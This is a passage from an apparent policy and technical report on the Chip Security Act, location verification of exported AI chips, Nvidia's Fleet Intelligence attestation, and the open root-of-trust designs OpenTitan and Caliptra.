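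The amendment also states that nothing in the law directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop or restrict a chip outside a permitted area. The same applies to location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The White House was still discussing such changes in August 2025, according to Taipei Times (2025).

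Under the Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches, nobody could cite the law as an order to require one, but the law would not stop a chipmaker from adding one. A separate clause preserves the powers Commerce already has under other export laws. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, therefore overstates the clause's effect when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A court might still decide that Commerce can't demand a kill switch under this law, but a foreign buyer would have less protection than under an outright ban.

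Huizenga's June amendment is weaker than the committee's March version in at least one way. The March version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (as quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The amendment requires it only as far as Commerce's recommendations to Congress allow. Commerce could also waive the rules if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

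By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. The Senate had already included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, endorsed a group of bills on chip sales to China for the final defence package. Citing anonymous sources, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland wrote that his was the last approval the Act and two related bills needed, and that negotiators had made minimal changes to them. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

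### How a ping limits where a chip can be

A network ping can limit where a chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times how long the signed reply takes to come back. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can't be further away than half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed.

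| Round trip | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the full speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

The fibre figures are the usual guide, but a cautious inspector would use the last column, because a smuggler could send signals by radio, which travels through air at almost the full speed of light.

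Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip in a Malaysian data centre just across the border. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds by the fastest possible route. If the chip answers in 10 milliseconds, it can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland, which is further away.

Countries that are closer together are harder to distinguish. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* uses Japan and China as a case study. Shanghai is less than 900 kilometres from Fukuoka in western Japan, so a landmark in Fukuoka would need a reply from a chip in under 6 milliseconds to rule out Shanghai. Inspectors would need landmarks close to the data centres they check, especially near borders.

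A slow reply doesn't show that a chip has moved. Busy networks and indirect cable routes add delay, so a chip in Malaysia might take 40 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in Singapore. Inspectors can repeat the test, because one fast reply is enough to limit how far away the chip could be. The time the chip spends signing its reply counts too, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance calculated from the speed of light in fibre. An inspector could subtract the signing time, but only if they knew reliably how long the chip's firmware takes to sign.

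Supporters of the method give different estimates of its precision. The CAIS Action Fund says a ping can place a chip within about 50 miles, while Fist told Reuters that it would identify the country. A signal takes about 0.8 milliseconds to travel 50 miles (80 kilometres) through fibre and back. A landmark in the same city might get a reply that quickly, but one in a neighbouring country usually would not. Fist's estimate is therefore safer, and it is precise enough for most export rules, which depend on the country.

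Satellite positioning is poor evidence of a chip's location because owners could fake the signals, and the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Internet addresses are also poor evidence. In October 2026, the security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's export-restricted B300 GPUs at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports Lava's warning that a proxy could have routed traffic through China from hardware somewhere else. A smuggler could also use a proxy to give a GPU in China a Malaysian address. A proxy would not defeat a signed ping, because it doesn't have the chip's key and forwarding the message to the real chip would delay the reply.

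*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of a secret key, which an owner might extract. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. An export regulator would have to distinguish many thousands of GPUs of the same model, which is much harder.

### Whether the industry could do it

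The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The CAIS Action Fund describes more specific objections. In a letter, trade associations said the technology needed to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before it became compulsory. They also pointed out that many data centres are not connected to outside networks, so a ping could not reach their chips. Another group, the Information Technology Industry Council, said tracking could make American chip companies less competitive.

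Pings are a problem for isolated data centres, but those sites could use inspections or company attestations instead. The demand for validation is harder to meet, because nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it worldwide. Commerce could avoid this problem by starting in one region, as the June text allows, and extending the rule if the method worked.

The claim that tracking was new and untested was already doubtful in March. Reuters had reported in 2025 that Google tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres, where it doesn't have to worry about a dishonest owner. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in, and had been demonstrating it privately for months. Nvidia still opposed compulsory tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's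 *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. Building the software and opposing compulsory tracking are compatible if the software worked only for cooperative customers, since a smuggler would try to defeat it.

In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately agreed that the company could carry out the bill's measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster is not a neutral source, because he wants the bill to pass, but his experience in chip design makes it less likely that he misunderstood a technical discussion. It also isn't clear which measures the representatives meant. Inspections are obviously feasible, but a ping that resists cheating is much harder.

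Nvidia may have said something similar before. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", but doesn't say when or where Nvidia said this. Nvidia's product is better evidence than either quotation that the company could build at least a basic location check.

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the bill's options and concluded that pings were the cheapest, according to Infobae's summary of the MIT Technology Review article. That is plausible, because once the software exists, an extra ping costs almost nothing, whereas every inspection needs someone to visit. The magazine also considered pings the hardest option to evade.

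The industry did not stop the bill, but it may have won more time. Foster originally wanted to give Commerce six months to write the rules, and the June text allows a year. Rehman, who has no legal background, assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the bill's deadlines, but offers no direct evidence. Rehman also objects that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than random inspections, because dishonest owners would have time to prepare for them.

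### From an optional tool to a condition of doing business

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, which it described as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to track temperature, power use and faults across their data centres. The software could read data from GPUs but not change how they worked. Nvidia repeated its August statement that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors, and added that they had no "hardware tracking technology". The announcement did not mention smuggling, but Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae.

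Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It was free and, at first, optional. In early November, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so Nvidia could put pressure on these companies without any new law or firmware.

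On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. These companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits. Nvidia said it would also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia was under political pressure at the time. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under US investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed said it complied with export rules. Huang returned after 11 days and was due to appear before congressional committees from 1 December, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. A Reuters report carried by The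 Standard said the requirement could help address some of the lawmakers' concerns.

In its announcement, Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the rule or what would happen to customers who broke it.

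Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quoted the company as saying that "tens of millions of GPUs" were in service in approved countries. If both figures count the same kinds of GPU, the software covered at most about half a per cent of them. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone, more than the total Nvidia was monitoring. Nvidia disputes the scale of the problem and told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was "a nonfactor".

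The requirement goes beyond the optional tools that Nvidia defended in 2025, because these customers can no longer decline the software and keep the same terms with Nvidia. But the software is still an ordinary program on the customer's server, and the customer's GPUs will keep working if the customer removes it.

### How Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU

Nvidia's technical post on the general release describes how the check works. The agent, which customers install, is open source, as are several Nvidia tools it depends on. The table shows the steps of one check, from the server to the result.

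| Stage | What happens | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The customer installs a program that reads data from the server, its GPUs and its network links | Open source |
| Request | The agent uses Nvidia's Attestation SDK, a set of programming tools, to request measurements from the GPU | Open source |
| Measurement | The GPU records hashes of its firmware and configuration | Closed firmware |
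| Signature | The GPU signs the measurements with its own key, which Nvidia's root certificate vouches for | Secret key; Nvidia controls the root |
| Verification | The Nvidia Remote Attestation Service receives the measurements and compares them with reference measurements | Closed service that Nvidia runs |
| Reference measurements | Nvidia creates the correct values when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware | Nvidia makes them from closed source |
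| Result | The service sends a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the customer sees it on a dashboard | Closed service that Nvidia runs |

Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It monitors older Hopper GPUs without attesting them, even though the H100, a Hopper chip, can produce signed attestation reports. An inspector checking Hopper GPUs would have to rely on data from software that the owner controls.

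### What an auditor can learn from the open agent

The agent's source code is most useful to customers who worry about surveillance. They can see which data leaves their servers and check that the agent contains no command to shut down or slow a GPU. Nvidia also lets them save sample output on their own machines and examine it. Customers who compile the agent themselves don't have to trust Nvidia's binary.

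A BIS inspector has to consider that the customer might be cheating. The customer can edit the open agent to report false temperatures or hide idle GPUs, but can't forge the signed measurements without the GPU's key. Nvidia could therefore open the agent without weakening that part of the check. The inspector still has to trust the firmware, the keys and the verification service, all of which Nvidia controls.

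The inspector would also rely on Nvidia for evidence about Nvidia's own customers. The company profits from its sales wherever the chips end up, so it has some reason not to investigate too closely, although a smuggling scandal can seriously harm it. BIS could reduce this dependence by running its own verification service, but it would still need Nvidia's reference measurements.

Even a perfect attestation system would not prove a chip's location. An owner could move a GPU from Malaysia to China and leave the original server running in Malaysia. The server could forward each attestation request to China and pass the GPU's signed answer to Nvidia. The signature would be genuine, so the GPU would pass. Only the extra travel time would reveal the move, and only if someone the owner could not influence was measuring it.

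According to Tom's Hardware, the software combines GPU data with measurements of network delay, but Nvidia's public descriptions don't make clear what takes those measurements. If the software's agent takes them, a dishonest owner can change them. A server at a known location that timed replies signed inside the GPU would be much harder to fool. Nvidia's technical post explains attestation in some detail but describes no location test. It mentions only that customers can group machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location.

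The May release may not have included a location test. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware still wrote that Nvidia had not released its tool for locating chips. The outlet may not have realised that the tool was part of Fleet Intelligence, or Nvidia may have added it later. BIS needs to know which explanation is right before it accepts the software's output as evidence.

The system also leaves a lot of control with customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every user. Customers can download reports on their GPUs, but an inspector would do better to request a new check during the visit than to accept a saved file.

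The Chip Security Act would not make Nvidia open any more of this system. Huizenga's amendment calls for public consultation and advice from security experts, but it does not require a chipmaker to publish source code or submit firmware for independent review. It also calls for companies to share information about chip security while "protecting confidential intellectual property". Commerce could still require a review when it writes the rules, and would have good reason to if it planned to accept Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply.

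The June text of the amendment would also allow Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to require companies to supply the information. This is more access than some of the bill's supporters suggest. The CAIS Action Fund, for example, says the data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. An open agent could show a customer what it sends to Nvidia, but not what Nvidia passes on to Commerce.

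### Foster's plan for licences

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae. Under that bill, companies would need a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before it connected. The bill would revive his other aim from May 2025, licence checks, which Reuters described as technically more complex than location checks.

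His plan supports the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's warning that location requirements could grow into controls on how chips work. The kill-switch clause in the current bill would not prevent this, because Congress can pass another law. Nvidia has also lost some influence in Washington. In 2025 it led a successful campaign to remove a different chip bill from the defence package, but a year later it could not keep the Chip Security Act out.

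Nvidia could not enforce a licence with software that owners can delete. The check would have to be in the GPU's signed firmware, as in Petrie's design. Foreign customers would then depend on closed code that could stop their chips, and would have a much stronger reason to demand to read it.

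## OpenTitan, a security chip with a public design

A licence check in a GPU's firmware would depend on the GPU's root of trust, and Nvidia's customers can't inspect the one in their GPUs. OpenTitan is a separate root-of-trust chip whose circuit source code anyone can read. Google and lowRISC, a British non-profit company, announced it in November 2019, and the first Chromebook laptops containing it were on sale by March 2026.

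### From bought-in chips to a shared design

Google began shipping devices with other companies' root-of-trust chips in 2009. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) calls these "black- or gray-box" products, because the vendors gave customers little or no access to the source code. By 2014, Google had decided it needed its own design to be sure of the chips' security. It was also finding it harder to buy chips with the right size, functions and price. Google developed a chip called Titan for its data centres and Android phones, but kept the design proprietary, according to Cadence, which sells chip-design software.

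Work on OpenTitan started in 2018. The partners included the drive makers Seagate and Western Digital, the university ETH Zurich and the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton. They published RTL, test code, integration guidelines and reference firmware under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the design, even in a commercial product.

The first design, Earl Grey, is a small standalone microcontroller. The project had validated chips in February 2024, which the University of Cambridge, where lowRISC originated, described as the result of five years of shared investment. Nuvoton started making the production version a year later. Google expected to put it in Chromebooks in 2025 and in data centres soon after, but both took longer. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced Chromebooks with the chip in March, when Google expected it to reach data centres later that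 year. By late November, lowRISC's *OpenTitan* reported that several unnamed Google products and services used the chip.

The partners are now working on a successor. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) says they will develop it publicly until mid-2027. The successor will have stronger memory protection and more encryption methods that should resist quantum computers.

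More than six years passed between the announcement of OpenTitan and the first laptops to use it. A government that wanted a new open root of trust in AI chips might have to wait about as long, unless the chipmaker could reuse an existing design. Petrie's estimate for a licensing prototype was much shorter, but it covered only firmware for existing hardware.

### What is public and what is not

When lowRISC announced the project, it said the partners had opened virtually everything they could "up to the 'foundry boundary'" (lowRISC's *Announcing OpenTitan, the First Transparent Silicon Root of Trust*). Foundries, the factories that make chips, usually keep their manufacturing data and standard components confidential. lowRISC now lists the parts, most of them proprietary, that a company has to get elsewhere before it can build the chip.

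| Part of the chip | Public | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital circuits, including the processor and encryption engines | RTL and documentation | Any changes that a manufacturer makes and doesn't publish |
| Random-number source and sensors | The digital circuit around the random-number source | The analog circuits |
| Memory and power supply | Digital controllers for the memory | The memory blocks and power circuits |
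| Firmware | Source for the start-up code, and reference firmware | Software specific to each vendor |
| Physical layout | The RTL from which engineers produce it | Probably the layout itself, because it contains the foundry's components |
| Testing | Test code and nightly results | Documents for security certification, which lowRISC gives to paying members |

Google's 2025 claim that the chip has a "fully transparent design and origin" is therefore too strong. But the public parts include most of what a reviewer would need to understand how the chip behaves. Reviewers can run the design in a simulator or on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, as well as read the code.

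### Checking a delivered chip

Someone who takes the security chip out of a Chromebook can't easily prove that it matches the published design, partly because the manufacturer may lawfully have changed it. OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that companies can modify the design without publishing their changes. A government that wanted to rely on such a chip would need a contract requiring the manufacturer to publish the exact version it built.

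The physical check described earlier, in which a laboratory strips and photographs the chip, would also be harder without the layout. Instead of comparing the photographs directly with the layout, the laboratory would have to work out the circuit from them and compare it with the RTL. It would have nothing public to compare with the memory blocks or analog parts.

The random-number source is the closed part that matters most. A dishonest manufacturer could replace it with a circuit whose output looks random but is predictable to the manufacturer. The public circuits around it would still work as described, and statistical tests would probably find nothing wrong. Owners can avoid part of this risk by creating their signing keys on another machine. But the chip generates the secret behind its own attestation identity, so the manufacturer might work out that secret and impersonate the chip,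 which would defeat a location check.

Outside researchers also can't simply order samples of the Nuvoton chips, which lowRISC says are "not open-market parts". The Stack's *Commercial production of OpenTitan is a RISC-V landmark* reports that selling them more widely would take much more work on services and support.

### How a buyer takes over the chip

OpenTitan divides the right to sign firmware between two parties. The "Silicon Creator", the organisation responsible for making the chip, signs a start-up program called the ROM extension. The owner signs the firmware that runs after it. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that the owner can't change the creator's part, so someone who buys a used chip has to trust the creator but not the previous owners.

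A draft specification from OpenTitan describes how an owner passes a chip to a buyer:

1. The owner sends the chip a signed command to unlock it. The command includes a random number that the chip replaces after each successful request, so nobody can reuse an old command.
2. The chip restarts and the ROM extension checks the signature. It then opens a spare page of memory for new settings. The owner can let the chip accept any buyer, or only one whose public key is in the command.
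3. The buyer writes its own public keys and settings into that page.
4. The buyer loads firmware signed with its own key into the unused half of the chip's storage and restarts the chip. If the new firmware isn't valid, the chip starts the old firmware again.
5. Once the new firmware is running, the buyer sends a signed activation command and the chip locks itself to the buyer's keys.

An older version, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, adds that the chip creates a new secret for each owner, which gives the chip a new attestation identity. A verifier can therefore tell that the chip has a new owner.

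An OpenTitan owner can change the published firmware, compile it, sign it and run it. Google says this reduces the need for co-signing, in which a customer needs someone else's signature as well as its own, and lets owners decide when to update. Nvidia's signature check prevents GPU buyers from running firmware they have changed and signed themselves.

A similar division could help with governance firmware. If the rule were in the creator's part of the firmware, owners could run whatever they liked above it but couldn't delete it. The ROM extension could check a licence at start-up, but it hands over control once it has checked the owner's firmware, so a meter would need hardware that the owner's firmware couldn't alter. Both the owner and the regulator would also have to trust whoever held the creator's signing key.

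Manufacturers can also disable ownership transfer. The older specification includes a "fixed owner" version of the chip, in which the ROM extension permanently holds one owner's keys. A chipmaker could therefore publish a complete design and still be the only company able to sign its firmware. This arrangement would probably suit Nvidia better than OpenTitan's usual one, and it would be enough for a regulator who needs to read the rule but doesn't want owners to change it.

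### Why the sponsors could afford to open it

Google uses root-of-trust chips in its products but doesn't make its money selling them. Few people choose a laptop because of its security chip, so Google gives up little if a competitor uses the same one. In 2019, Cadence called the basic security mechanisms and digital circuits "commodities" and good candidates for open-sourcing. The encryption methods are also public standards. The code that manages Nvidia's GPUs is much less of a commodity.

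The partners also share the cost of testing, which is high for a chip that has to resist physical attacks. A drive maker and a cloud company need many of the same tests, so they have little reason to write them separately. The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, and by early 2025 it had about 1.5 million lines of code, a third of them describing hardware. According to Google, open development also lets engineers keep working on the project when they change employers.

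Nobody seems to have published OpenTitan's total cost. lowRISC says that the partners contributed both money and engineers, and that membership fees pay for servers, circuit boards and tools. Google describes the chip as "low-cost" but gives no price. This makes it hard to tell how much the partners saved compared with buying a closed chip, but Google decided to use OpenTitan in its own products, which suggests that it found the cost acceptable.

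Google says that OpenTitan could also make a company less dependent on any one supplier, because the company could use several or control the whole manufacturing process. But Google names only Nuvoton as a manufacturer of Earl Grey. A second manufacturer could start from the same RTL, but it would need its own memory and analog parts and would have to repeat the physical testing. This gives Nuvoton some protection from competitors even though most of the design is public.

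The partners avoided two of the obstacles that Nvidia might face in opening its firmware. They wrote OpenTitan from scratch, so they didn't have to remove other companies' code, and contributors sign agreements that cover copyright and patents. lowRISC is careful about whose code it accepts, because one contributor could expose every user of the design to a lawsuit. Most contributions therefore come from members and universities, although anyone can read the design.

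lowRISC earns money from what it keeps private. In January 2026 it introduced cheaper memberships for companies that want its integration guides, checklists and certification documents, according to lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026). Gold members also get early warning of security problems before fixes are ready. This helps them protect their products, but a government that wasn't a member would learn of the problems later.

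### Testing, certification and flaws

The strongest independent test of the finished chip came from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. Its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how the laboratory opened the chips with acid and precision milling, then tried to disrupt their calculations with lasers. The team also looked for secret keys in physical signals the chips give off while they work. It assumed an attacker would have the chip in hand and very good equipment, as a state trying to defeat a governance rule might.

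Fraunhofer AISEC says that the work identified vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip, but its account describes the methods in much more detail than the results. Google and lowRISC, two of OpenTitan's developers, also took part in the project. Other laboratories can use the published tests to repeat the measurements or add their own.

Experts have tested OpenTitan thoroughly, but it may not be certified. In July 2026, lowRISC described its designs as "security certified" without naming a certificate, and its project page says only that OpenTitan can meet the requirements for certification. Fraunhofer AISEC's laboratory site has the highest certification under Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, but that certification doesn't cover OpenTitan.

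Public RTL has let outsiders find and repair flaws. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) reports that Meza and colleagues traced how information moved through the controller for memory that manufacturers can write only once, and found a weakness. On a closed chip, they could have reported a symptom at most, but here they located the cause and wrote a hardware patch, which the project accepted.

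*SYNFI* (2022) warns that an attacker could use OpenTitan's public design to find weak points. It presents a tool for analysing how chips respond to deliberately caused faults, and proposes testing the chip's protections rigorously before manufacture.

Such searches have since become cheap. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in several open roots of trust. One scan of OpenTitan's ROM extension cost about $47 and found three flaws, and one scan of Earl Grey's top-level RTL cost about $146 and found five. OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed that all eight were real and previously unknown. The team counted missing protections as well as direct security failures, so some of the flaws may be hard to exploit.

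The team behind these discoveries had ties to OpenTitan. Most members worked at Google during the research, and one, Miguel Osorio, had co-written Google's 2025 announcement about OpenTitan. But they published their tool, and anyone could run something similar on the public code for less than $200.

MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details partly because nobody can repair a flaw in finished circuits. They don't say whether the eight flaws affect chips already in Chromebooks. Defenders can check an open design for flaws before manufacture, but publishing it also helps attackers find any that remain afterwards. These are reasons to publish a governance module's design well before production and to keep as much of the rule as possible in firmware that the vendor can update.

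### A small chip beside the processor

OpenTitan is a limited precedent for AI chips because Earl Grey does none of the main processor's work. Google could publish Earl Grey's RTL without revealing anything about how a laptop or server processor gets its speed. Earl Grey's connections are also modest, and lowRISC is adding a newer type to the next version because the older ones can become bottlenecks for modern devices, particularly in data centres.

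A separate chip could still hold a key for location checks, or keep a server from starting until it had checked the other components' firmware. But it couldn't count an accelerator's calculations without a signal from inside the accelerator. An owner with physical access might also be able to cut the connection or send the chip false readings.

A version of OpenTitan called Darjeeling is meant to go inside a larger chip. OpenTitan's datasheet gives 1 gigahertz as an example clock speed for Darjeeling's faster section, so an open root of trust doesn't have to be slow. Rivos, a start-up designing chips for AI work, adapted OpenTitan to sit on the same piece of silicon as its processors, and lowRISC says Rivos has announced the use of Darjeeling in its production server chips. Rivos was also developing a GPU when Meta agreed to buy it in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Is Said to Acquire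 Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* (2025).

This is closer to what a governance rule would need, because the root of trust would be much harder to disconnect. But the Apache licence doesn't require Rivos or Meta to publish their changes to Darjeeling, or anything about the processors around it. Baker and colleagues' warning about a decoy root of trust would therefore still apply.

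## Caliptra, a shared open security block inside proprietary chips

Caliptra comes closer than OpenTitan to what a governance rule would need, because its designers meant it to sit inside other companies' chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. They publish the RTL and firmware of a small root of trust, which any chipmaker can build into a CPU, GPU or other data-centre chip while keeping the rest of that chip secret. Nvidia has helped open one kind of security circuit, although no public source confirms that any of its accelerators contains it.

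### Four founders, one design

Caliptra began at the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. Phoronix's *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust* reports that all four companies took part in the announcement at OCP's 2022 summit. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written soon afterwards, says Nvidia joined later and had not yet begun contributing. By December, CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open chip designs, had taken over hosting the code and counted Nvidia among Caliptra's founders (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Microsoft joined CHIPS Alliance as a Platinum member and Nvidia as a Silver one.

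The four founders make up Caliptra's technical committee, which decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's project presentation, *Caliptra*. If each company has one vote, any three can overrule the fourth, so Nvidia alone could neither block a change nor push one through. The committee also controls the Caliptra trademark. Outsiders can attend meetings and, after signing a licence agreement, contribute code.

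Caliptra has the same permissive Apache 2.0 licence as OpenTitan, but its specification, first released by CHIPS Alliance (2024) and OCP, states that chipmakers should adopt the code without modification. The trademark gives the founders some power to insist on this, because a manufacturer must complete an audit before it can claim to use Caliptra, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. A company could still build an altered version, but it would risk losing the right to the name.

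Version 1.0, from spring 2024, gave a chip an identity and let it record and attest its firmware. Version 2.0 followed in July 2025, adding signatures designed to resist quantum computers and an optional larger subsystem that also handles secure boot, updates and recovery. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the RTL for version 2.1 that October, with quantum-resistant key exchange and a system for managing the keys of encrypted storage drives.

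The block is tiny, at about a quarter of a square millimetre according to the specification, and it needs less than 200 milliseconds to start and create its keys. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), lists 1,640,145 logic gates for the complete version 2.1 subsystem. At about four transistors per simple gate, that is roughly 7 million transistors, not counting memory, compared with about 80 billion in an H100. About 62 per cent of the gates belong to the encryption engines and the circuits that store and move keys. A competitor who studied the whole design would learn almost nothing about how a GPU multiplies matrices.

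### How a chip starts with Caliptra inside

Chipmakers can use Caliptra in two ways. In passive mode, the vendor's own code runs the start-up and Caliptra keeps the record:

1. When the power comes on, Caliptra and the vendor's start-up processor both begin running code from read-only memory.
2. Caliptra decrypts the chip's unique secret and derives its first keys from it.
3. The vendor's code loads Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra checks the signatures, records a hash of the firmware and starts it.
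4. The vendor's code hashes the next program it wants to run and sends Caliptra the hash before starting that program. Each later program does the same for the one after it.
5. Once the chip is running, a verifier can ask Caliptra for a signed statement of the hashes it has received.

The vendor may have to run some of its own code before Caliptra's firmware is ready. Caliptra's read-only code can hold up to eight hashes from this period. If the vendor sends more, the chip must switch attestation off until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

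Version 2.0 added a subsystem mode, which gives Caliptra more control over the chip's firmware. Caliptra checks and records the firmware of a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit, before letting that processor run it. The control unit then fetches the chip's remaining firmware and submits each piece to Caliptra for authorisation.

### Deriving each secret from the last

Caliptra's identity comes from a standard method named DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), in which each stage of start-up gets a secret made from the previous stage's secret and a hash of the code that runs next:

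S(n+1) = KDF(S(n), H(code n+1))

H is the hash function. KDF stands for key derivation function, which turns its inputs into a new secret and which nobody can feasibly reverse. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* notes that HMAC, a common cryptographic function, can serve as the KDF.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose each program is three bytes long, and its hash is the remainder when the first byte plus twice the second plus three times the third is divided by 101. To derive the next secret, the chip adds the hash to the current secret, cubes the sum and takes the remainder after division by 101. The chip's starting secret is 58. In the altered version, someone has changed one byte of the first program from 7 to 8.

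| Step | Approved firmware | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 12, 7, 30 | 12, 8, 30 |
| Hash of the first program | 15 | 17 |
| Secret after the first program | 66 | 99 |
| Second program | 5, 40, 9 | 5, 40, 9 |
| Hash of the second program | 11 | 11 |
| Secret after the second program | 13 | 22 |

The second program is identical in both columns, but it receives a different secret because the first program changed. Anyone could undo this toy arithmetic and recover the 58, but Caliptra uses 384-bit hashes and derives its secrets with a 512-bit version of HMAC, so in practice an attacker can't work back to the earlier secret or find a different program that leads to the same result.

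The real chain starts with two steps that don't involve firmware, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for Caliptra's read-only code. Caliptra first derives a manufacturer's identity from the chip's unique secret and a fixed label. It then mixes in random data that the owner may have written into the chip, which produces an owner's identity. Firmware first affects the third secret, which takes in the hash of the first program the vendor can update, firmware version numbers, the public keys of the vendor and the owner, and whether debugging is on. A chip with debugging unlocked therefore has a different identity from the same chip in normal use, even with the same firmware. A fourth secret adds the hash of the main Caliptra firmware.

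Caliptra derives a pair of keys from each secret, and each stage signs a certificate for the next stage's public key. The certificate for the first updatable program contains that program's hash, which a verifier can read. An attacker who altered the program would also get a valid certificate, but it would be for a different key and contain the altered program's hash. The altered program could not pass as the approved version, because the chip would never give it the approved version's private key. Before handing control to later code, Caliptra also erases each secret that code has no right to use.

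Legitimate updates also change the identity, so a chip could lose access to anything it had encrypted under the old one. Caliptra has a separate set of keys for this, one for each security version of the firmware. Suppose the highest possible version is 10. Caliptra applies a one-way function to a secret three times to get the key for version 7, and twice to get the key for version 8. Firmware at version 8 can apply the function once more to get version 7's key and read the old data, but version 7 can't reverse the function to get version 8's key. Licensing code could use such a key to protect the serial number of the last licence it had accepted. The record would survive an update, and an owner who went back to older firmware could not read or forge it.

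### What a correct hash leaves out

Like Nvidia's own attestation, Caliptra can prove which closed firmware a chip has loaded, but not what that firmware does. If the H20 had contained Caliptra in 2025, Chinese officials could have confirmed that the chip was running Nvidia's official firmware, but they wanted to know whether that firmware had a backdoor.

The hashes also come from the vendor's side of the chip. In passive mode, Caliptra doesn't read the GPU's firmware, so the start-up code could be written to send the hash of one program and run another. A draft of the version 2.1 specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lists this as an attack and gives no countermeasure next to it. Subsystem mode makes the attack harder, because Caliptra checks the control unit's firmware before that firmware runs. But that firmware is usually the vendor's own code, and it selects which programs to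 present to Caliptra afterwards.

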